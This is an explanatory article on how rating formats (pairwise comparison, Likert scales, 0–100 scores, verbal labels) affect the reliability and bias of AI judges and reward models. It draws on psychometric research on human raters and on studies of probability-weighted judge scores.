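# Does the rating format change how reliable AI judges and reward models are?

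## What is a rating format, and what would make an AI judge reliable?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates text, usually written by another language model but sometimes by a person. Its prompt contains the text, a request for a verdict and often a rubric, which gives the criteria for each score. Developers use AI judges to evaluate large sets of answers without human raters. The rating format is the form the verdict must take, such as a choice between two answers, a number or a word.

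A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, used to train another model. Lambert (2025) describes the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the ratings instead of people, so a fault in its ratings can pass into the model trained on them.

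### One judgment in four formats

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why the Moon has phases. Answer A explains that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon goes round the Earth. Answer B is longer, reads well, and blames the Earth's shadow, which is wrong. A developer who wants a verdict on these answers could ask for it in any of these ways:

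| Format | What the judge reads | Possible verdicts | Verdict here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Both answers together | A, B, sometimes a tie | A |
| Five-point rating | One answer at a time | 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) | A: 5, B: 2 |
| Numeric score | One answer at a time | 0 to 100 | A: 93, B: 31 |
| Word | One answer at a time | poor, fair, good | A: good, B: poor |

Pointwise scoring means rating each answer by itself, on any scale. The five-point rating uses a Likert-type scale, which is a short ordered scale, usually of five or seven points, often with a description for each. A numeric scale such as 0 to 100 has few described points or none, and a verbal scale is an ordered set of words. Researchers used most of these formats with human raters long before language models existed. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists listwise judging, in which the judge orders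 several answers at once.

Pairwise comparisons and rating scales can be combined. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version whose even number of steps rules out a tie. A format therefore sets both how many answers the judge sees and how many steps the verdict can take. An experiment that compares a plain A-or-B choice with separate five-point ratings changes both at once, so a difference in the results does not by itself show which change caused it.

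A comparison shows which of two answers is better, but not how good either one is. If both answers had blamed the Earth's shadow, the judge would still have had to pick one or call a tie. Separate ratings would have shown that both were poor, but they don't always show which answer is better, since two answers of unequal quality may each get a 4. The tie rate is the share of pairs that get equal ratings. Ratings are easy to convert into preferences. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) just checks which answer has the higher score, or the higher place in a ranked list. Converting comparisons into scores requires a statistical model.

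### Reliability, validity, calibration and bias

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements of the same thing agree. To repeat an AI judge's measurement, a developer might run the same prompt again, reword the instruction, swap the order of the answers, or use another judge. A reliability figure means little unless the reader knows what varied between the repeats. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, separates the consistency of one judge under fixed conditions from the agreement between different judge models. Even under fixed conditions, a judge's verdict can change because language models normally pick their words with some randomness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated samples from a single prompt measure only this randomness, not whether a new wording would change the verdict.

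*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the model, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold together as the measuring instrument. On that view, a developer who moves a judge from a five-point scale to a 0–100 scale has a new instrument and has to test it again.

Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. A judge can be perfectly repeatable without being valid. Suppose experts, whose ratings we treat as correct, score four answers 5, 4, 2 and 1. The two bad answers are long, and the judge favours length, so it scores the four answers 2, 1, 5 and 4 on each of ten runs. These scores never match the experts', and they put only two of the six possible pairs in the right order, where coin tosses would average three. More runs would not correct the scores, because the judge would favour length each time.

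*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two tests. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. A judge that gives every answer a 3 keeps its verdict with probability 1 after the first kind of edit and changes it with probability 0 after the second. Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of these two probabilities is possible. This matters for comparing formats, since a judge may look more stable on a scale with few steps simply because there are fewer scores to choose from.

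Calibration is how well a score or stated probability matches the human rating or success rate it stands for. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being correct. If about 90 are correct, the judge is calibrated for that group. If only 60 are, it is overconfident, though it may still rank those answers correctly above the ones it scored lower. A judge can also be calibrated but unable to tell good answers from bad ones, as when half of all answers are correct and it assigns 50% to every one. *Dear Algo* makes the same distinction, noting that agreement or correlation does not calibrate a numeric score. A verdict of "A is better" can be checked for calibration only if it comes with a probability.

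A judge is biased when something that should not matter systematically shifts its verdict. With position bias, the judge favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and with scale bias, the range, numbers or labels of the scale shift the verdict. Averaging many runs reduces random noise but does not remove bias. If answer A always appears first, a preference for the first answer will remain even after a thousand runs. A strong bias can even make a judge look more reliable, as the preference for length did above.

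Papers define reliability differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts validity and resistance to bias as parts of it. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a review protocol in health and educational measurement, defines reliability much more narrowly as the ability to tell items apart, and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. By the protocol's definitions, a judge that gives every item a 3 has perfect agreement with itself but no reliability, because its scores don't distinguish between items.

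### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart recordings into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One marks 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If both sorted at random at those rates, their expected agreement would be 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

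Correcting for chance agreement can greatly lower a judge's score. If people find 90 of 100 answers acceptable, a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

Chance also distorts comparisons between formats. Two raters who pick at random, with every option equally likely, agree half the time on two options, a fifth of the time on five points and about 1% of the time on a 0–100 scale. Raw agreement can therefore fall on a finer scale even if the raters are just as reliable. Unweighted kappa corrects for chance agreement but treats 71 against 72 as the same disagreement as 0 against 100. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

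Rank correlation asks instead whether two raters put the items in the same order. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks, so that 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Without ties the formula is

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. For the length-loving judge, each of the four ranks is off by 2, the squares add up to 16, and the correlation with the experts is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Kendall's version counts pairs: two in the right order minus four in the wrong order, over six, gives −0.33. A variant, Kendall's tau-b, adjusts for ties, which coarse scales can produce in large numbers.

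The intraclass correlation (ICC) works on the scores themselves. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write every score as an overall average, plus the item's true difference from that average, plus a constant bias of the rater, plus noise. The ICC is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between items. In the absolute-agreement form,

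ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise variance)

where rater variance is how much the raters differ in their general level. The consistency form leaves rater variance out of the denominator. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest reading values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and anything above 0.9 as excellent.

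The measures can give different results when one rater is more generous than another. Suppose people give five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and the judge gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The Spearman correlation is 1 because it uses only the ranks, which are identical. The consistency ICC is also 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is lower because it counts the gap between the raters' average levels (4 and 6) as error. The item variance is 2.5, the noise is zero, and the variance between the average levels is 2, so the ICC is 2.5 / 4.5, or 0.56. If the judge were 4 points too generous, it would drop to 0.24, while the rank correlation would still be 1.

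In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) choose the absolute-agreement ICC for this reason. Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation between raw scores, is also unaffected by a constant shift. To compare one judge's scores across scales of different lengths, they first map all scores to a common 0-to-1 range.

Whether the shift matters depends on how the scores are used. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for choosing the highest- and lowest-rated items, but not for selecting everything above a fixed score. In the example above, people and the judge choose the same best answer, but with a pass mark of 6, people pass one answer and the judge passes three.

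Published ICC values are hard to compare for two reasons. First, the ICC depends on how much the rated answers differ in true score. A judge with a noise variance of 1 and no rater bias has an ICC of 0.8 on answers whose true variance is 4, but only 0.2 on answers whose true variance is 0.25. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can result from this lack of variety. Second, averaging several raters' scores raises the ICC. If one judge has an ICC of 0.5, the average of six such judges has an ICC of about 0.86. Li and colleagues therefore report the reliability of a single rater separately from that of a panel's mean score.

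### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise wins into one strength per answer. It gives the probability that answer i beats answer j as

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j)))

where s_i and s_j are the strengths. If answer A has strength 1.5 and answer B has 0.5, the gap is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and A should win 1/1.37 of the time, or 73%. Equal strengths give 50%. Add an answer C at −0.5, and B should beat C 73% of the time and A should beat C 88% of the time. The model thus assumes that all answers sit on a single line. A judge that reliably picks A over B, B over C and C over A fits no set of strengths.

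In practice, one uses the formula in reverse to estimate the gap from the win rate. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

The formula uses only the gap between two strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes no prediction. The strengths therefore have no fixed zero, and a high strength means "better than the others", not necessarily "good". Reward models that learn from comparisons have the same limitation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

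The size of the estimated gap between two answers comes from the judge's inconsistency. If a judge picks A over B in all 100 comparisons, a larger gap always fits the results slightly better, so the estimate grows without limit. When those are the only two answers compared, a perfectly consistent judge's choices show which answer ranks higher but not by how much.

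## What has research on human raters found about response formats?

Psychologists were comparing ways of collecting judgments long before people used language models as judges. Measuring quality by pairwise comparison goes back largely to Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, and the short graded scale to Rensis Likert a few years later.

### Thurstone's comparisons and Likert's sums

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), starts from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several days won't always prefer the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression a sample makes on an observer fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The share of wins then shows how far apart the two most common values are:

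S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations within one judgment. x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve below which the area equals sample 1's win rate. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are independent and equal in size, and the gap between the two values is 1.41 × x₁₂, in units of that size. If sample 1 wins 76% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.71 and the gap is about 1. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

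The correlation r matters because the two impressions can affect each other. An observer in a generous mood overrates both samples, which makes r positive. At r = 0.5, the same 76% win rate would mean a gap of only 0.71. Contrast lowers r, because a very good sample can make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought this effect was slight for complex things such as handwriting, and set r to zero.

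Paired comparison assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale and that the observer can always choose between two items. It doesn't require observers to be good with numbers or to mean the same thing by a 4. Pooling many people's choices requires a further assumption, which Thurstone considered safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices". In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone points out that the proportions record similar judgments, not correct ones, so a high win rate doesn't prove correctness.

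Likert's 1932 method requires more of respondents, who mark how far they agree with each of several statements, usually in five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher numbers the steps 1 to 5, reverses the numbers for statements worded the opposite way, and adds them up. This assumes that people can turn a feeling into one of five steps, that "agree" means about the same to everyone, and that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Likert checked the last assumption by comparing the plain numbers with a more elaborate scoring based on the normal curve, and the two gave almost the same results. The choice of five steps had less support. *Strongly agree* (2019), a University at Buffalo press release about later experiments, notes that there is no conclusive evidence that Likert tested it.

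Adding up many answers lets random errors partly cancel. Most of the reliability figures below come from such totals, but an AI judge often rates an output only once.

### How many options can people use?

If items are spread evenly in quality and a perfect rater sorts them into k equal steps, the scores miss the differences within each step, which make up 1/k² of the total variance. That is 25% with two steps, 11% with three, 4% with five, 2% with seven and 1% with ten. So even a perfect rater gains little from having more than about seven steps.

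Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, found much the same by simulation. They generated answers to 30 questions for samples of 50 to 500 respondents, varying the correlations between questions from 0.2 to 0.9 and the number of options from two to nine. They measured reliability as internal consistency, or how well the answers to different questions agree. Reliability fell with fewer than four options and barely rose with more than seven, and validity followed the same pattern. But simulated respondents don't get confused by a long scale unless the simulation includes that effect, so this kind of study can show the drawbacks of a short scale but not those of a long one.

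Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated all five aspects on eleven scales, in random order. Ten of the scales had from two to eleven options, and the last asked for a number from 0 to 100. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table gives the correlation between the two occasions (retest), the internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha), and the correlation between the combined answers and an overall rating of the same place.

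| Options | Retest | Alpha | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

A rise in retest correlation from 0.88 to 0.94 halves the share of variance that comes from error, from 12% to 6%. Two-point scales did significantly worse on retest than scales of six to ten points, and the 101-point scale did significantly worse than the eight- and nine-point scales. The differences in alpha and in the last column were not significant. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten options and see less justification for five. Their retest figures don't really support rating five lower, since the five-point scale did not differ significantly from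 any other.

The drop at 101 points is also hard to interpret, because the way people responded changed along with the length of the scale. They circled a printed number on the other scales but had to think of a number and write it down on this one. The 101-point scale's good score in the last column is hard to interpret too, because the overall rating was also a number from 0 to 100.

A larger experiment put the limit slightly lower, at six options. Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, randomly assigned 1,358 students to groups that filled in a personality questionnaire with between two and eleven options per question, or with a slider. The questionnaire's 44 questions produce five trait scores, so each score combines several answers. Scores were less precise with two to five options, and neither going beyond six nor using a slider improved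 precision. Correlations with outside criteria did not follow the same pattern, so a longer scale can make scores more repeatable without making them better at predicting something else.

*Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?* (Dawes, 2008) reports an experiment in which interviewers telephoned three random groups of the public, of 300, 250 and 185 people, and asked eight questions on a five-, seven- or ten-point scale. After conversion to a score out of ten, the five- and seven-point scales gave the same average, and the ten-point scale gave an average 0.3 points lower. The spread and shape of the answers differed little between scales. An average of 7.5 on a ten-point scale may therefore reflect the same opinions as a converted average of 7.8 on a five- or seven-point scale. The experiment did not measure reliability, although people often cite it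 alongside those that did.

Researchers have studied how many options a rating scale should have since the 1920s and have never fully agreed. Preston and Colman list several studies in which the number of options made little or no difference to reliability, and one from 1960 that favoured more than 20. Eli Cox offered a reason for the disagreement in a 1980 review, which *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises. Extra options let a rater give more information if the rater can tell them apart, but otherwise they add noise. The balance depends on the question and the rater, and Cox concluded that no single number suits every case, though two or three options are too few and more than nine are not worth having.

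### Words, numbers and the middle of the scale

Researchers also disagree about how much it helps to label every point on a scale in words. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1991) estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that had interviewed the same people three times. Questions with more verbal labels tended to be more reliable. But those questions also differed in topic and wording, so the labels may not have been the cause.

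Jon Krosnick and Matthew Berent's 1993 article is a standard citation for labelling every point on a rating scale, but their experiment changed two things at once. One version of a question labelled every option and also branched, so the interviewer first asked which side a person was on and then how strongly. The other version labelled only some options and did not branch. The first version was more reliable. *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives*, an election-study report on experiments of this kind, attributes the whole difference to branching. Splitting one hard choice into two easy ones therefore has better support than labelling every point, for which the evidence is weaker than the citations suggest.

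The numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret its verbal labels. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some saw the points numbered from 0 to 10, and the rest saw them numbered from −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. Schwarz and colleagues argue that people read 0 as an absence of success but −5 as outright failure. To test this, they showed 22 students a rating that someone else had given their own health. The students guessed that this person had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month if the rating was −4, but 1.0 times if it was at the same position on the 0 to 10 scale, numbered 1. Since the students were not rating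 themselves, reluctance to admit failure can't easily explain the result.

Researchers also disagree about whether to include a middle option. Leonard Simms, who led the Buffalo experiment, favours an even number of options. Simms says in the University at Buffalo release that people pick the middle when they don't know, don't care or want to be done, and that this adds noise. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* argues that without a middle option, neutral people have to give a false answer, and it cites a meta-analysis that found odd-numbered scales more reliable and valid. Both can be right, depending on how many respondents are truly neutral and how many are lazy. Reversing the order of the options seems to matter less. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* found little effect on students' average scores, although some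 indicators of careless answering did change.

### Common errors of human raters

Studies of human raters often describe four habits. Leniency is scoring everything too high. Central tendency is staying near the middle of the scale. The halo effect is letting an overall impression influence ratings of separate qualities, as when a teacher who enjoys an essay's style also marks its facts too generously. Acquiescence is agreeing with a statement regardless of its content, so the same person agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet".

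A lenient rater can still put everything in the right order, but central tendency, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale, makes mistakes in the order more likely. Suppose three essays deserve 2, 5 and 8 out of ten, and a rater with this habit gives them 4, 5 and 6. The gaps are a third of their proper size, so a random error of one or two points can now put the essays in the wrong order.

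Halo and acquiescence are harder to notice because they can make a rater look more reliable. Cronbach's alpha rises when the answers to several questions go up and down together, which a halo causes. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* reports that differences in how people use a scale account for up to 25% of the variation in scores and can artificially raise reliability. It also cites a study in which a six-point scale contained more of this unwanted variation than a four-point one. Some of the apparent gain in reliability from longer scales may therefore come from people's habits rather than finer judgment.

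Asking raters to compare two essays removes some of these errors. A lenient rater raises both essays, so the difference between them stays the same. Raters can't pick a middle option if ties aren't allowed, and there is no statement for them to agree with. Comparison doesn't remove the halo effect, however. A teacher asked which essay has the better facts may still choose the one with the better style.

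### Forced choice and the problem of comparing people

People have a reason to flatter themselves on personality questionnaires, especially when a job depends on the result. An applicant asked to rate "I finish what I start" from 1 to 7 will probably answer 7. A forced-choice questionnaire instead presents two statements that sound equally good, such as "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily", and asks which is more accurate, so the applicant can't claim both. This only works if the statements are equally attractive, because otherwise the applicant picks the more flattering one.

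The drawback is in the scoring. Suppose a questionnaire has 30 such pairs on three traits, and each choice adds one point to a trait. Everyone's points then add up to 30. A person whose true levels are 9, 8 and 7 may make the same choices as one whose levels are 4, 3 and 2, and get the same scores. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning they show how a person's traits compare with each other but not how the person compares with anyone else. The fixed total also creates false correlations. If someone scores higher on one trait, their total on the others must be lower. With five traits whose scores vary equally, the correlations between the scores must average −0.25, even if the traits themselves are unrelated.

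Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a way to avoid this problem in 2011. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses a version of their method and explains how it works. The model is based on Thurstone's idea that each statement has a hidden appeal to the person, who tends to choose the statement with the greater appeal. A statement's appeal depends on the person's level of a trait and on how strongly, and in which direction, the statement reflects that trait. The researcher estimates the trait levels that best explain the person's choices, instead of counting the choices.

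A small example shows how this can recover a person's overall level. Suppose two traits, orderliness and sociability, each have a population average of 0. Person P has levels 2 and 1, and person Q has −1 and −2. The first pair is "I keep my desk tidy" against "I enjoy parties". The choice depends on orderliness minus sociability, which is 1 for both people, so it can't separate them. The second pair is "I keep my desk tidy" against "I avoid parties". "I avoid parties" appeals less as sociability rises, so this choice depends on orderliness plus sociability, which is 3 for P and −3 for Q. Together, the two pairs give enough information to work out both traits.

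Pairs of the second kind bring back the original weakness, because one statement often sounds better than the other. Okada and colleagues addressed this by rating how desirable each statement was and using an optimisation program to choose 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point desirability scale.

Comparisons between chatbot answers similarly leave out the overall level of quality, so Bradley-Terry strengths have no fixed zero. Determining that level requires something other than more comparisons of the same kind, such as including an answer of known quality.

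### Comparative judgment in schools

Thurstone listed scales for handwriting and English composition among the uses of his law of comparative judgment, and some examiners now mark schoolwork by comparison. Teachers read two essays at a time and choose the better one, and software fits a Bradley-Terry or similar model to their choices to place all the essays on one scale. The method appeals because strict and lenient teachers only have to agree on which essay is better, even if they disagree about what deserves a B.

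A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, which is too many to compare, so teachers judge only a sample. They would learn little from many of the pairs, because one essay is clearly better than the other. The information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first essay wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match but less than 0.05 when p is 95%. Adaptive comparative judgment, which the British assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt developed, therefore uses earlier results to pair essays of similar estimated quality.

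Early trials reported very high reliability, often above 0.9. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment objected in 2015 that the adaptive pairing itself inflates the figure. The usual statistic, called scale separation reliability, is the share of the spread in estimated quality that is left after subtracting the estimated error:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − average error variance) / variance of the estimates

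If all the essays were equally good and the teachers tossed coins, some essays would still win their first few comparisons by luck. Adaptive pairing would then match them mostly with other lucky essays. They would win about half of these comparisons, but the model would rate their opponents as strong, so their estimates would stay high. With random pairing, they would win about half their comparisons against average opponents, and their estimates would fall back towards the middle. Under adaptive pairing, unlucky essays would keep low estimates for the same reason that lucky ones keep high estimates, and the formula would count the resulting spread as real differences in quality. Bramley's simulations produced high reliability figures even from random verdicts.

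The objection applies to the statistic and does not show that teachers compare essays badly. A safer check is to split the teachers into two groups, select pairs separately for each group to judge, and correlate the two sets of results. If the teachers decided by coin toss, the correlation would be near zero.

### Human ratings of text

The closest human counterpart to an AI judge is a person who rates computer-written text. In 2010, Anja Belz and Eric Kow compared two formats for such ratings in three pairs of experiments on the fluency and clarity of texts. In each pair, one experiment used a rating scale and the other asked people which of two texts was better and by how much. People agreed more with each other and with their own earlier verdicts when they compared texts. The comparisons also revealed a larger number of significant differences between the systems that had written the texts.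 Because people also judged how much better one text was, these results support showing two texts together, but not necessarily asking for a bare choice of A or B.

Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad (2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. In best-worst scaling, people see four items and pick the best and the worst. A person who picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D has settled five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. An item's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. The researchers used both methods to collect judgments of how positive or negative about 3,200 English words and phrases are. They then randomly split each method's judgments into two halves, scored the items from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Best-worst scaling was more reliable for the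 same total number of judgments. However, the items were words and short phrases, and comparing four long answers would take much more reading.

RankME, which Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser introduced in 2018, combines a comparison with a free numeric scale. People see the outputs of several systems side by side and give each a number relative to a reference text with a fixed score. Their ratings were more consistent than those from ordinary scales. Li and colleagues cite RankME as evidence that fine or continuous scales make human raters more consistent than coarse ones. But seeing the texts together or having a common reference could have helped as much as the finer scale.

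### Which findings may not hold for a model?

Effects that follow from arithmetic apply to any rater. A two-point scale loses detail, and adaptive pairing can inflate a reliability figure, whether the rater is a teacher or a language model.

The limit of about seven options is less certain. Preston and Colman connect it to George Miller's 1956 argument that people can tell apart only about seven levels of something at once. That argument concerns human memory and attention, so it gives no reason to expect the same limit in a language model. Even so, by the 1/k² calculation, a judge without this limit would gain at most 2% of the variance from using more than seven steps, provided it uses the whole scale. If all the answers deserve between 80 and 100 out of 100, a judge using a five-point scale may give them all a 5, and a finer scale would then help much more.

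Human raters get tired and bored, which has no obvious equivalent in a model that receives each answer in a new prompt. Preston and Colman's respondents answered 55 nearly identical questions in one sitting, and the two researchers admit that carelessness may have affected the results. Li and colleagues shuffled the order of items for their human raters partly to limit such effects. People in a retest also sometimes remember what they answered a week earlier, while the model has no access to its earlier answers, so a retest correlation of 0.9 may mean something different for people than for models.

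The human experiments on text don't separate two possible explanations for why comparisons did better. One is that people's standards drift over a long session, and a second text gives them something to judge against. In that case, a model that reads the same rubric every time may gain less from comparing. The other is that it is easier to see a difference between two texts than to put a number on one, and that advantage could carry over to models.

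Models can also make human-looking errors without having human motives. Okada and colleagues gave nine language models 50 invented personalities to play, and had them answer the same 60 statements twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On seven-point ratings, trying to impress consistently shifted the answers a lot in a flattering direction. When the models instead chose between statements in matched pairs, the shift was much smaller, and the scores still largely matched the invented personalities. This shows that forced choice can limit this kind of distortion in models as well as in people. It doesn't show that AI judges are lenient, because the models were describing a character, not judging someone else's text.

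## Should a rating be read from the judge's text or from its probabilities?

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An AI judge that prints a 7 has therefore also produced a probability for 6, 8 and every other score, but most developers read only the printed number.

Using the probabilities takes a few steps. The developer asks for a score alone, say from 1 to 9, and reads the probability of each allowed score at the place where the score belongs. Some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't scores, so the developer divides each figure by their sum to make them add up to 1. The last step is to turn them into one rating. The mode is the most likely score. The expected score is the average of all the scores, weighted by probability:

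expected score = sum of (score × its probability)

Suppose two answers both explain the Moon's phases correctly, but answer A is a little clearer.

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Mode | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7 | 7.3 |
| Answer B | 35% | 50% | 15% | 7 | 6.8 |

The answers have the same mode, but A has a higher expected score. The printed text from a single run can't show this difference. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the judge prints 7 for both. At temperature 1, it picks each score with the probability it assigned to that score, so A scores higher 52% of the time, the two tie 34%, and B scores higher 14%.

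The expected score, unlike the mode, relies on treating the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, as Likert's sums do. Averaging also doesn't remove biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### Where the weighted score comes from

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed the weighted score for AI judges to fix two problems. On some tasks, the judges gave mostly one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale. They also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

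Liu and colleagues tested the probability-weighted score on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.35 to 0.40. With GPT-4, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.42, but Liu and colleagues argue that ties inflate the unweighted figure. The original evidence for the weighted score was therefore modest, at least for the stronger judge.

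### The mode against the expected score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a much broader test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained for judging. They used two sets of answer pairs with a known better answer. The first was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The second was the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges all agreed. A judge earned 1 point for picking the right answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong answer.

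Each judge used three formats, both with and without writing an explanation before its verdict. In pointwise scoring, it rated one answer at a time from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it read both answers and rated each. In pairwise ranking, it read both and said which was better. Across four judges, three formats, two prompts and five test sets, the expected score was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

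In pointwise scoring without explanations, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. On MT-Bench, it raised Llama's accuracy from 71.9% to 81.5%.

Ties account for nearly all of the expected score's gain over the most likely score. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counts as half correct. The expected score got 72% of those pairs right, which accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, of the 4-point gain. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected score got 69% of them right, which accounts for 6.7 points of a 7.1-point gain. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. The expected score therefore helps mainly with close calls, and a developer who only needs to separate very good answers from very bad ones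 will gain less.

Wang and colleagues also measured squared error, which is higher when a judge is confidently wrong and lower when it is unsure about pairs on which people disagree. Using the expected score instead of the mode cut GPT-4o's error from 0.145 to 0.097 on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs.

A later test with newer models supports the same conclusion. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small judges released between 2024 and 2026 on five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100. In most runs, the expected score correlated better with the reference ratings than the mode did.

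### Does a finer scale solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues repeated the pointwise test with scores from 1 to 99, a longer scale that might be enough to prevent ties. They also rounded the expected score to a whole number to see how much of its advantage comes from decimals. The table gives the RewardBench results for judges that wrote no explanation.

| Judge and method | Ties, 9 points | Ties, 99 points | Accuracy, 9 points | Accuracy, 99 points |
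|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mode | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, rounded expected score | 16% | 3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o, expected score | – | – | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama, mode | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama, rounded expected score | 26% | 7% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama, expected score | – | – | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The longer scale barely improved results from the mode (the most likely score), and GPT-4o gave tied scores more often than on the shorter scale. One reason is that judges give round numbers more probability. In one test, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 3.6%, but each adjacent number only 0.2%. The mode is therefore usually a multiple of 5, however many other numbers the scale has. The longer scale wasn't necessary for the expected score, which already had decimals.

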